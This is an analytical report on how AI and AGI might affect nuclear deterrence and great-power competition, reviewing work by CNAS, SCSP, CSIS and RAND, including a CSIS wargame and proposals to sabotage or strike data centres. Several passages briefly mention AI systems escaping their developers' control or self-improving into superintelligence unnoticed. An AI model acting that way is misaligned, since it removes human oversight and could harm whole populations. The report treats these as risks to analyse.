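Researchers mention better warning more often than any other benefit of AI. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could improve the detection of attacks and make second-strike forces more resilient. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, also lists greater confidence in warnings as a possible gain. Geist and Lohn explain that a government that fears a surprise attack wants to be able to launch quickly, but that being ready to do so makes a false alarm more dangerous. They say more reliable warning would ease that conflict.

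How much it would help depends on the circumstances of the alarm. Suppose a warning system checks for missiles once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks, or about once every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about one alarm in 500 is real, so officers have good reason to doubt an alarm.

Now suppose a war has begun, and leaders put the chance of a nuclear attack this week at 5 percent. The chance of a false alarm that week is about 1 percent, so leaders who hear an alarm should think it about 83 percent likely to be real (0.05/0.06). The system is as accurate as before, but leaders are now much more likely to believe a false alarm. An AI that reduced false alarms tenfold would cut the chance of one that week to about 0.1 percent. But leaders would then be about 98 percent sure that any alarm was real, so the few remaining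 false alarms would be harder to catch.

Nobody can be confident of achieving such accuracy, because there are no records of real nuclear attacks for an AI system to learn from. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that developers would have to rely on simulated data. He expects users to trust many new military systems too much at first, and possibly too little later, after the technology has improved. Geist and Lohn's workshops similarly concluded that the riskiest period would be just after AI makes a new capability possible.

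AI could also help by making governments better informed. If each side could see that the other was not preparing an attack, both might need fewer weapons. Geist and Lohn point out that this works only if both sides have similar intelligence and are really peaceful. If only one side had good information, the other would feel more exposed. They also consider a country giving its rival the software it uses for advice on escalation. The rival would be less likely to misjudge the country's limits, but it could also learn to go right up to them or to fool the software.

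Other uses of AI carry less risk. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), sees opportunities in planning, predicting maintenance needs, and keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. Better decoys would also help, because a country that is confident it can hide its launchers has less reason to use them early.

Some measures against entanglement need little or no AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled command systems from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. In the Taiwan example, a firebreak might block any attack on a site with possible nuclear links until an officer had examined it properly. This would work only if the site were already on a list of such sites, and China has good reason not to tell the United States where its nuclear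 communications sites are. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. The two governments could use it to share information about these systems, so that a stray drone near a missile base was less likely to be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war.

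## Does CNAS expect the first country with AGI to dominate?

The CNAS report on nuclear stability classifies the ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Two other CNAS reports deal more directly with what AI could do for the country that leads in it. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel writes that AI promises to change warfare "even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons". Sixteen months later, in *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes writes that success in building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". Drexel's reasons don't support a forecast of dominance, although his claim sounds like one.

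### More fundamental than nuclear weapons

Drexel's main reason is that armed forces can use AI so widely. Nuclear weapons are used almost entirely for deterrence, while AI can improve everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. He compares recent advances in AI to the early days of steam and electricity, which improved existing tools and made new ones possible.

Electricity changed nearly everything an army does, but it didn't let one great power ignore the others, because they all had it. Nuclear weapons barely changed how supply convoys work, but they changed which wars governments were willing to start. AI could therefore transform how armies fight while the threat of nuclear retaliation still limits what they can win.

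Several of Drexel's points also count against lasting dominance. He notes that America's decisive nuclear lead over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and gave way to a decades-long stalemate. He adds that less advanced countries can easily adapt new AI tools for the battlefield, which limits the influence of the two leading countries. He also expects progress to be incremental, over years rather than months.

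He nevertheless wants the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China. His argument is mostly about who will set the rules for using AI in war, state surveillance, genetic engineering and preventing catastrophes. He expects little Chinese cooperation in these areas, and fears that two nearly equal rivals would abandon restraint to compete. He also thinks that China's weak safety culture is a greater danger than any failure of diplomacy or industry forums, and that spreading American AI might therefore do more good than limited safety agreements.

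So Drexel wants superiority mainly as a means of setting standards, and he doesn't present it as a way to disarm China. It might backfire even as a way to set standards, because a country that is far behind also has a reason to cut corners.

### What Stokes assumes

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes CNAS's 2026 report as assuming that AGI is inevitable, but Stokes assumes this only for the sake of argument and does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive. He draws his evidence from the history of US-China competition, international relations and global security.

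This makes the report useful even to readers who think AGI is unlikely. But no country has ever had AGI, so the argument depends on how good its comparisons are. The report also uses "AGI" to mean only a system with human-level abilities, and it is easier to doubt that such a system would bring dominance than to doubt that a superintelligence would.

Stokes considers four interpretations of China's intentions and concludes that a messy, changing mixture of all four fits best. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but China's AI community doesn't organise itself around AGI as Silicon Valley does, and it may never do so. If that is right, China could become much stronger militarily by applying less ambitious AI while American officials watched for signs of AGI.

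The report proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. Influence over the information that people around the world receive.
3. New military capabilities.
4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend or escapes their authority.
5. Political effects that follow from the other changes.

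A country can lose power through these mechanisms as well as gain it. The first country to build AGI might also be the first to lose control of it, or might suffer political turmoil as machines replaced workers. For this reason, Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society.

Growth would also take time to change the military balance. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and AGI raises one country's annual growth from 3 to 10 percent. After ten years, its economy is about 1.9 times as large as its rival's (1.10^10 / 1.03^10). That would pay for many more ships and missiles, but the United States and South Korea already have a far larger economic advantage over North Korea.

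Stokes divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is about to get it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. A government that is behind might try to stop its rival in the second phase and copy or sabotage the rival's system in the third. In the fourth, the countries would compete mostly on how well they used AGI.

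Stokes acknowledges that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe it. A policy of acting "before China gets AGI" would then have no clear deadline. He recommends a technically sophisticated system for tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading models. It might show how much computing power China has, but a secret improvement in training methods would be harder to detect.

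### From capability to military power

New military capabilities are the mechanism closest to RAND's wonder weapon. The summary of CNAS's report doesn't mention nuclear forces, and it states the limits on AGI in general terms. A country must apply AGI to gain wealth, power or influence from it. AGI must be able to do a particular task, the task must be valuable, and AGI must do it more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Stokes expects that turning capability into power will sometimes be unworkable.

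For example, suppose an intelligence agency receives 100,000 satellite images a day, and an analyst needs five minutes for each. The work takes about 8,300 hours and costs $500,000 at $60 an hour. An AGI that used $8 of computing per image would cost $800,000. The agency should keep its analysts if it only wants to update its maps, but the AGI may be worth the extra money for following missile launchers that move every hour, because it could examine the images in minutes.

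But the agency could also use an ordinary image-recognition program, which might find most of the launchers just as quickly for a few hundred dollars. AGI has to do better than specialised software as well as people, and good specialised software already exists for many military tasks.

AGI would add more where no such program exists, for example in planning a campaign, recognising a new kind of deception or designing a better sensor. An agency can check an image-recognition program against photographs of known launchers, but a commander has no comparable way to check a plan for a war that hasn't happened. Users would therefore often find it hardest to know whether to trust AGI on the tasks where it has the fewest alternatives.

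Even a correct answer may not bring a large military gain. An essay in Perry World House's collection divides AGI's possible advantages into better decisions and faster ones, and argues that political and military realities limit both. For example, an aircraft carrier travelling at 30 knots takes about six days to sail from Hawaii to Taiwan. If AGI reduced two days of planning to a minute, the carrier would arrive on the sixth day instead of the eighth. Those two days could matter a lot in an invasion, but a smarter system could not save another two unless someone built a faster ship or stationed the carrier closer.

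The essay also argues that even a wonder weapon would not remove the limits on turning military capability into political results. A 2025 CNAS commentary in The Center Square shares this emphasis on use. It says that AI companies' publicity feeds the belief that AGI is imminent, and that careful, evidence-based deployment is missing.

### Could one capability be enough?

Someone arguing about many tasks and their costs might overlook one task that matters more than all the rest. Finding missile submarines may well be that task, because they are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy.

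A February 2026 paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. The next ten years would bring a century of progress at the old rate, so by 2040 the technology would reach a level otherwise expected around 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. OpenAI concludes that armed forces have no organisational structures or experience to prepare them for such a pace.

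OpenAI offers this as a scenario to reason from and does not predict it. Faster science would also not speed up the installation of working sensors by the same factor. Suppose a new detection network normally takes four years to design and eight to build and install. Doing the design work ten times as fast would cut the total by only 30 percent, from 12 years to 8.4. To save much more time, AI would also have to speed up the factories and the ships that lay the sensors.

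However, cost would be a weak obstacle. A government willing to consider the $3.5 trillion missile shield that Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours might think $1 trillion was a bargain for a network that reliably tracked submarines. The requirement that AGI be cheaper than the alternatives excludes many routine uses, but few capabilities that could decide a nuclear war. The tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware that Pimpale forecasts would make cost even less of an obstacle.

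Britain is the major nuclear power most exposed to an attacker that can find submarines, because all its nuclear weapons are on them. It has four missile submarines and normally keeps at least one on patrol. An attacker would know where to find those in port, so if only one were at sea, tracking and sinking it while destroying the base could disarm Britain. The same sensors would not be enough to disarm Russia or China, which also have missiles in silos and on trucks.

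Even against Britain, the attacker would need more than a sensor. It would also need a weapon close enough to sink the submarine before the crew could launch, and confidence that no second submarine had left port unnoticed. The United States and France might also retaliate on Britain's behalf. A single capability could therefore remove Britain's ability to retaliate without giving the attacker control over Britain's allies, or over Britain while they protected it.

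This case exposes a gap in the conversion argument, which explains well why AGI's many ordinary uses would not automatically add up to dominance but gives less reason to rule out a rare but enormously valuable capability. Fearon and Winter-Levy make better arguments against that possibility, based on testing, countermeasures and the variety of nuclear forces.

### Rehearsing an intervention

Some of Stokes's recommendations seem to fit the view that the first country with AGI will dominate. He wants the government to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

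As Wilkins reports, Stokes describes how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or a cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He wants officials to study sabotage, diplomacy and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China has finished its system. He asks them to work out which facilities they would attack and with what weapons, and to consider the risk of a general war.

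Recommending that officials study a strike is different from recommending the strike. Stokes said at an event in September 2026 that agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to earlier policymakers learning how nuclear weapons worked before setting policy. Participants in an exercise could well conclude that no realistic amount of intelligence would justify bombing China.

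His scepticism about dominance should also make a strike harder to justify. Suppose Chinese dominance and a general war would be equally bad for the United States, and that a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping the programme and a 10 percent chance of starting the war. The strike then reduces the danger only if AGI would otherwise have more than a 20 percent chance of giving China dominance (0.10 / 0.50). Someone who thinks AGI is hard to turn into power would probably put that chance below 20 percent.

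Data centres are vulnerable. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither country has nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that attacking China's data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it reckless to attack them over how China might use them in future.

Loss of control is a separate reason to plan. A Chinese system that escaped its developers' control could harm the United States even if it never made China more powerful. But an American system would pose the same danger, and the two governments might deal with it better by warning each other and shutting systems down together.

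The proposal to steal AGI fits Stokes's argument better. If power comes from using the technology, a country that comes second can still catch up by copying it quickly. Stokes thinks China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify this legally and morally. But he notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to collect technological secrets. A copied model would also be of limited use without enough computing power to run it.

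The Perry World House essay draws a calmer conclusion from similar doubts about AGI's power. It argues that if policymakers understood AGI's limits, they would have less reason to race or keep their work secret, and preventive war should be unlikely. Stokes's preparations make more sense if some leaders don't accept those limits, or if the sceptics are wrong.

### Different questions, and some disagreement

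The two reports don't contradict each other, since a technology can transform every army without making the first country to have it dominant. Drexel writes about the spread of AI through warfare and society, and Stokes about what a country would gain from AGI in particular.

Drexel and Stokes disagree about diplomacy. Drexel considers cooperation with China so unlikely that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible, although he supports continued work on norms for AI in nuclear command. Stokes wants a channel for talks with China that would cover AGI, and rejects a choice between "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation". Events between the two reports may explain some of the difference. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up such a channel.

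*Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a CNAS commentary in The Dispatch, is more doubtful. It says that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control or survive it. It says concern about a "strategic and permanent advantage" has already started a race and led to calls for a Manhattan Project and for military pre-emption. It recommends humility and precautions against the worst outcomes.

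It also raises the possibility that an AGI able to improve its own design could become a superintelligence before people realised what was happening, which would weaken Stokes's argument. In that argument, a state has to turn AGI into power, and budgets, testing and training slow it down. A superintelligence might do much of that work itself by designing the factories, writing the military plans and finding the cheapest way to carry them out. It would still need materials, time to build and some way to deal with a rival's nuclear weapons, but government delays would offer less protection.

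## What do SCSP and CSIS say about AGI and nuclear weapons?

Stokes, writing for CNAS, argues that a country that builds AGI still has to turn it into power. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) gives that step much less attention. In a January 2025 memo to Donald Trump's transition team, SCSP explains in some detail how the United States could build AGI first, and then promises dominance "for the next century". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has mostly studied how AI might affect the decisions of governments that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons.

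### From the national AI commission to SCSP

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, finished its work in October 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* reported that the team behind the commission's 756-page final report would carry on with Schmidt's own money. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes SCSP as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another Schmidt foundation. Its first board included Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Delaney examines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

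SCSP's chief executive, Bajraktari, told senators that he and Schmidt founded the organisation at Henry Kissinger's urging. They modelled it on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Kissinger led in the late 1950s and which dealt directly with nuclear strategy. SCSP credits that project with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns. It hopes to have similar influence over American technology policy before 2030, and a short memo telling a new president what to do fits that aim.

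The commission's claim about war was more limited than that of the 2025 memo, in which AGI and the right organisation are enough to "secure dominance". In its final report, quoted in SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), the commission predicts that American forces will beat technologically advanced opponents "only if" they bring AI into their sensors, command systems, weapons and logistics more quickly. This makes AI necessary for victory but not sufficient. A country could adopt AI quickly and still lose because it ran out of missiles, or win the conventional war and still face nuclear retaliation.

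### The steps from AGI to dominance

The memo's case for AGI is mainly economic. The Special Competitive Studies Project expects AGI to shape economies as machinery, electricity and digital computing did, and says the United States led in all three. It then compares the United States with China at the start of 2025. The United States was ahead in technical performance, and its private AI investment in 2023 was almost nine times China's. China was better organised, with two Beijing institutes openly pursuing AGI while Washington had no named national programme. In infrastructure, the United States had half of the world's largest data centres, but China generated about twice as much electricity (8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, against 4,439).

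All of this bears on who might build AGI first. None of it measures what AGI would do in a war.

SCSP mainly proposes running several "moonshot" programmes at once. It argues that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country can try different approaches in parallel. One would be a computing cluster led by a general on a military base in the Washington area. A six-month steering committee, modelled on the 1940 committee that drove the development of radar and the atomic bomb, would report directly to the president. SCSP also wants a national infrastructure bank to finance the largest projects.

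Parallel programmes would raise the United States' chance of getting AGI more than its chance of being the only country that has it. Suppose each American programme has a 30 percent chance of success by some date, independently of the others, and China's overall chance is 66 percent. With one American programme, the chance that only the United States has AGI by then is about 10 percent (0.30 × 0.34). With three, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7^3), but the chance that only the United States has AGI rises to just 22 percent, and it is about twice as likely that both countries have it.

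In response, SCSP proposes counter-proliferation. It wants officials to find the chokepoints in AGI development and apply the methods they already use against the spread of weapons, such as export controls and denying rivals technology. It would restrict exports of source code, hardware designs and training data, and require stronger cybersecurity at AI developers. These measures could lengthen a lead, but the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and a century-long lead would require the measures to keep working against every rival throughout that time.

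SCSP also asks the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. These options would cover only systems that a rival has turned into weapons against the United States. SCSP's examples are platforms for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and propaganda. Stokes goes further and wants officials to study strikes that might come before China had finished its system. SCSP doesn't explain how a president would know that a system had become a weapon, or how China might respond to an attack on a data centre on its own territory.

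| Step from AGI to dominance | What SCSP offers in the memo |
|---|---|
| Build AGI first | Parallel programmes, a steering committee, new funding |
| Keep rivals from catching up | Export controls, cybersecurity, action against theft |
| Put AGI to military use | A government computing cluster, but no account of which military tasks would change |
| Defeat the rival's own AGI | Options to attack hostile systems |
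| Escape the rival's nuclear retaliation | Nothing |
| Keep the advantage for a century | The promise itself |

The SCSP memo mentions nuclear weapons only as history, when it refers to the Manhattan Project and the atomic bomb. It does not discuss whether Chinese or Russian forces could still retaliate against a United States that had AGI. Even its list of the weapons that counter-proliferation officials already cover includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons but not nuclear ones.

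This may be less of an oversight than it seems. SCSP doesn't define "dominance", and in the same conclusion it writes of keeping America "at the helm of the global technological frontier". If dominance means leadership in technology and industry, a rival's missiles hardly matter. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in computing by the 1980s, and could be just as far ahead of China in AI. But the Soviet Union could still have destroyed American cities, so the precedent supports only dominance in this sense. The memo doesn't argue that the United States could control a nuclear-armed China.

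### Does SCSP make the argument elsewhere?

The missing steps would most likely be in a companion memo on the armed forces, SCSP's *Defense Transition*, also from January 2025. *Defense Transition* says that AGI could "reshape the global balance of power" and transform warfare. For the first claim, it cites the last page of the AGI memo, which contains the promise of dominance. Neither memo makes the military argument itself.

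The defence memo recommends that the Pentagon bring the leading AI companies together, help them overcome obstacles and protect their staff, buildings and intellectual property. In return, the companies would help the armed forces adopt AI and look for weaknesses in rivals' systems. SCSP warns that by the end of the decade the American military could be only the fourth most powerful entity in the country, behind three AI developers. This ranking makes sense only as a comparison of AI capability, because the military would still have thousands of nuclear warheads and the companies would have none.

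Other parts of the same memo make lasting dominance look unlikely. SCSP writes that the American lead in AI is not "guaranteed to last" and that China can often copy American achievements quickly. It also says that defence now dominates in several domains of warfare, citing *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034-2044* (Hammes and Montgomery, 2024). In that paper, which gives their own views and not SCSP's, the two advisers point to advances in sensors, command systems and mass-produced precision weapons. If defenders have the advantage, a country would find it harder to impose its will on a major power, even leaving nuclear weapons aside.

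SCSP's drone figures suggest that production capacity is another limit. The American Replicator programme was expected to deliver fewer than 10,000 drones in two years, while Ukraine's annual production capacity grew from 300,000 in 2023 to 4 million in 2024. Better AI would make each drone more useful but would not by itself close a gap that large.

In January 2025 SCSP wanted "technological supremacy" for the armed forces, but by September its aims had become more modest. In *Offset-X Evolved*, Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) recommend an "offset" strategy, which uses strengths in technology to cancel out an opponent's advantages. They say this strategy does not pursue "presently unrealistic supremacy". In the report's opening letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari add that many innovations "no longer bestow lengthy or enduring advantages". They think armed forces now have to keep updating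 and adapting what they have. This is hard to reconcile with a century of dominance unless AGI is an exception, which the letter doesn't claim.

Lyons and colleagues also describe an imaginary war in 2027 in which China takes Taiwan and the United States loses. American companies lead the world in AI throughout, but the government is too slow to use it. Tens of thousands of drones are lost in the first days, and American factories are only starting to build replacements. When troops report software faults, the fixes take weeks, and by then the fighting has changed. SCSP calls the scenario strictly hypothetical, and the story supports SCSP's case for faster procurement. Still, it shows that SCSP's defence staff can easily imagine a country leading in AI and losing a major war. This is Stokes's point about turning capability into power, which the AGI memo does not address.

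Schmidt and Bajraktari come close to the question of nuclear survival when they write that in modern war "there is no place to hide", citing aircraft carriers, airfields and columns of tanks. They think this favours defence but also raises the risk of pre-emption. Truck-mounted missile launchers depend on hiding too, so the statement, if literally true, would be alarming for Russia and China, as well as for the United States. In the imaginary war, Chinese drones, satellites and unmanned vessels become effective at hunting submarines. SCSP mentions only losses of attack submarines, but an ocean full of Chinese sensors would also be a problem for American missile submarines. However, carriers and tank columns are much easier to find than submarines or dispersed launchers, and SCSP's examples don't show that these harder targets can no longer hide.

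### A CSIS experiment on AI in a nuclear crisis

CSIS's most systematic work on AI and deterrence is an experiment by its Futures Lab, which studies strategy with wargames and data. *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues, describes the experiment's two tabletop exercises, held in early 2023. All 29 players had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised "Green State", which had a treaty with a small ally, "Orange State". Orange had a maritime dispute with "Purple State". Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability.

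The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The estimate put the two countries roughly level. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

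Each exercise had three rounds. In the first, the players chose three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24, with six each for diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). In the second, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at bases in Orange. Half got through, and four of Green's military advisers died. In the third, Purple threatened to use nuclear weapons and attacked Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and submarine ports with conventional weapons. These are the entangled targets that worry Acton and Talmadge. Purple's moves followed a script, so it escalated no matter what the players did.

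CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they first chose, how severe those responses were, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several instruments of power. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose stronger conventional attacks. They argued that a strong attack might end the crisis and would make up for what they didn't know. Players who did know chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out.

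The first round showed hints of the same pattern, although average severity was equal in the two groups. Players who knew about Purple's AI picked the mildest options ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who didn't know chose level 3 more often, apparently to test how Purple would react. It made up 60 percent of their choices, compared with 36 percent for those who knew.

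CSIS takes these results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but they are too weak to support that conclusion. Even if not knowing about a rival's AI raised the share of players choosing some forceful option from 30 to 50 percent, a standard test with 14 or 15 players in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would have required about 90 players in each group. The players also discussed the crisis with others in the same room, so their choices probably influenced one another, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

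The one positive result, the stronger attacks in the third round, also needs caution because it may be a fluke. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent threshold would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent. However, the players' stated reasons make the finding more believable than the statistics alone would.

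CSIS acknowledges that it had few observations and recommends larger studies with more players from outside the United States. It also suggests testing different levels of AI, including a rival with none and a rival with more, which would fill the most important gap. CSIS writes that "varying levels" of AI had no observable effect on strategy, but the experiment varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. Neither group faced an opponent with a clear lead in AI, let alone one with AGI. The rules also gave both countries a second-strike capability, so the exercise could not test whether AI might take it away.

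The experiment is more useful on secrecy. If the third-round result holds up, governments may act more aggressively when they can't tell what a rival's AI does. A secret AGI programme on a military base would put Beijing in much the same position as the group without the estimate. CSIS therefore wants rivals to discuss "open algorithms", as they once agreed to let each other's aircraft photograph military sites. It thinks agreements about attacks on the networks that process information and support decisions may soon matter more than counting weapons. A state that blinds its rival by attacking these networks could trigger an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Dead Hand. Some players worried about a slower risk, that a rival's AI, cut off from new data, would give its leaders outdated advice.

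The players were imagining the AI of early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. They treated AI as a tool that helps staff sort information, and CSIS was confident enough in that view to tell officials to "stop worrying about Skynet". Current AI agents can do much more of the work themselves, so repeating the experiment might produce different results even with the same rules.

### Early-career papers on nuclear command

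CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues trains young specialists. In December 2025 it published *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 papers by graduate students and young professionals in its 2025 class. Each participant had to write a piece during the six-month programme. Mid-career specialists mentored them, and senior experts reviewed the papers. The papers are a good guide to what new entrants to the field are thinking about, but they have less standing than research by CSIS's senior staff. CSIS itself takes no policy positions.

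The editor, Doreen Horschig, writes in her introduction that AI and other new technologies shorten decision times, blur the line between conventional and nuclear operations and make miscalculation more likely. Three of the papers deal mainly with AI in arms control or nuclear command. In one, Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics at MIT, considers what it would take to trust AI in nuclear command. He divides nuclear command into monitoring the situation, planning, deciding, directing forces and managing them, and thinks AI will almost certainly enter some part of it. His main point is that commanders need assurances about the worst case as well as good average performance. Engineers can now prove worst-case guarantees for some kinds of AI system.

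A toy example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a warning program takes two sensor readings, h and v, and computes a score of 2 × max(0, h − 4) + max(0, v − 3). It raises an alarm if the score is above 10. The sensors read h = 5 and v = 6, and each may be wrong by up to 1. Then h lies between 4 and 6, so the first part of the score lies between 0 and 4. The value of v lies between 5 and 7, so the second part lies between 2 and 4. The total score must therefore lie between 2 and 8, so no sensor error of that size can cause a false alarm. The proof covers every combination of readings in the range, which testing could not do.

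Engineers can apply the same method to a neural network by working out such ranges layer by layer, but the ranges usually widen with each layer, and in a large network they may become too wide to prove anything. The guarantee is also useless if an enemy shifts a reading by 3, which is beyond the assumed limit, or if the formula is a poor measure of whether an attack is under way. Fishberg describes the goal as proving that a system will never fail "under standard operating conditions", but conditions during a nuclear attack would be far from standard.

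Fishberg is writing about a country's own command system, but an attacker would find his standard even harder to meet. A president considering a disarming strike would want a guarantee that an AI system had found every Chinese launcher. Nobody could give that guarantee, because knowing the limits of a sensor's error doesn't reveal how much China might be hiding. This supports Fearon's argument that the attacker could not have good reason to trust the plan.

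Fishberg also gives reasons to doubt SCSP's counter-proliferation playbook. Inspectors can identify nuclear material by its isotopes, but algorithms have no such signature. Data centres have many civilian uses and are hard to monitor, and anyone with access to software can copy or change it instantly. He thinks treaties on chemical and biological weapons offer some lessons but not enough. He would prefer governments to extend the taboo on nuclear use to AI that nobody can verify. Such a norm might keep unreliable software out of launch decisions, but it would do little to stop a country from building AGI.

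CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) records a January 2025 event at which speakers argued over how far nuclear command should rely on AI.

### CSIS and decisive advantage

Web searches found no CSIS paper on whether AGI could give one country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. One may exist, since CSIS publishes a great deal on AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page for early 2026 lists work on AI agents, chip exports to China and the Pentagon's AI strategy.

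CSIS's mid-2026 newsletter *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* comes closest to giving a general view of AI progress. It criticises both enthusiasts and people who fear catastrophe for expecting AI to arrive everywhere at once, "like a flood". CSIS expects it to "percolate" unevenly through the economy. Its evidence is that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had stayed remarkably stable, while layoffs in the technology industry had passed 115,000 by May.

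The newsletter doesn't discuss AGI and deterrence, so it isn't a CSIS forecast that AGI will bring no sudden military advantage. Law firms and insurers may take years to adopt a technology, while a navy with one urgent task and a large budget could adopt it much sooner.

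## Would a lead in AGI come suddenly and last?

Whether a lead in AGI would be decisive depends on how large it is, how long it lasts and how quickly the leading country can turn it into weapons. A small lead may produce nothing that defeats the forces a rival already has, and even a large one may run out before the new weapons enter service. The cyber advantage that Danzig describes is perishable, but a country can use it in time because an exploit is software that works as soon as someone has written it. A network of underwater sensors takes years to build, which gives the rival time to respond.

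### Mazarr's case for a gradual transition

Michael Mazarr of RAND makes the fullest argument that there will be no sudden lead. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published early in 2026, replies to a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had compared a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than its advocates suggest. He also expects progress to be uneven, so that neither country faces a rival that is ahead in everything. He thinks superintelligence will probably require new ways of training models and more varied computing systems, which will make progress more uneven still. He concludes that no single moment will let one country impose "absolute hegemony", so he prefers mutual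 restraint and resilience to threats of sabotage.

The essay, which appeared in the RAND team's newsletter, is a forecast supported by little data. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold would change his conclusion, and that governments might act on a belief in sudden change even if it was wrong.

Gradual progress can also have abrupt effects. In the earlier example of 200 launchers, suppose an attacker's chance of missing each one halves every year, from 2 percent to 0.25 percent after three years. The chance of destroying all 200 rises from about 2 percent to 61 percent (0.9975^200) without any breakthrough. The rival would have three years to respond, but only if it knew how fast the attacker was improving.

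Unevenness doesn't necessarily favour stability either. A country that is level with its rival in most areas could be far ahead in ocean sensing, and that lead might matter more than all the rest. Several technical paths make it harder for one country to block the others, but also make it more likely that one of them finds a method its rivals aren't watching for.

### Four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, RAND, January 2026) is a more detailed study of what AI would change in war. It examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The researchers call their assessment preliminary.

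They expect AI to favour large numbers of cheap machines over smaller numbers of better ones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example, in which 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 simpler drones. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at every opponent, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. The fighters score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

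The drones might also cost less. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about two thirds as much as 300 crewed fighters.

Under the square law, a country behind in AI could offset a fourfold disadvantage in quality with twice as many aircraft. But if the aircraft met in separate duels, a fleet's strength would be proportional to its numbers, not to their square, and the fighters would win easily (9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950). A leader that used AI to run its factories could also have both the better aircraft and the larger fleet.

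The contest between hiding and finding matters most for nuclear forces. Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI may help hiders more than finders, partly because of the limits Geist describes on combining sensor data. Their version of his "fog-of-war machines" would also move forces during gaps in satellite coverage and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion.

If this is right, a country a year behind in AI could still protect its launchers from the leader. Geist is one of the seven authors, so this isn't independent support for Geist's argument. No one has yet tested the idea with advanced AI systems on both sides.

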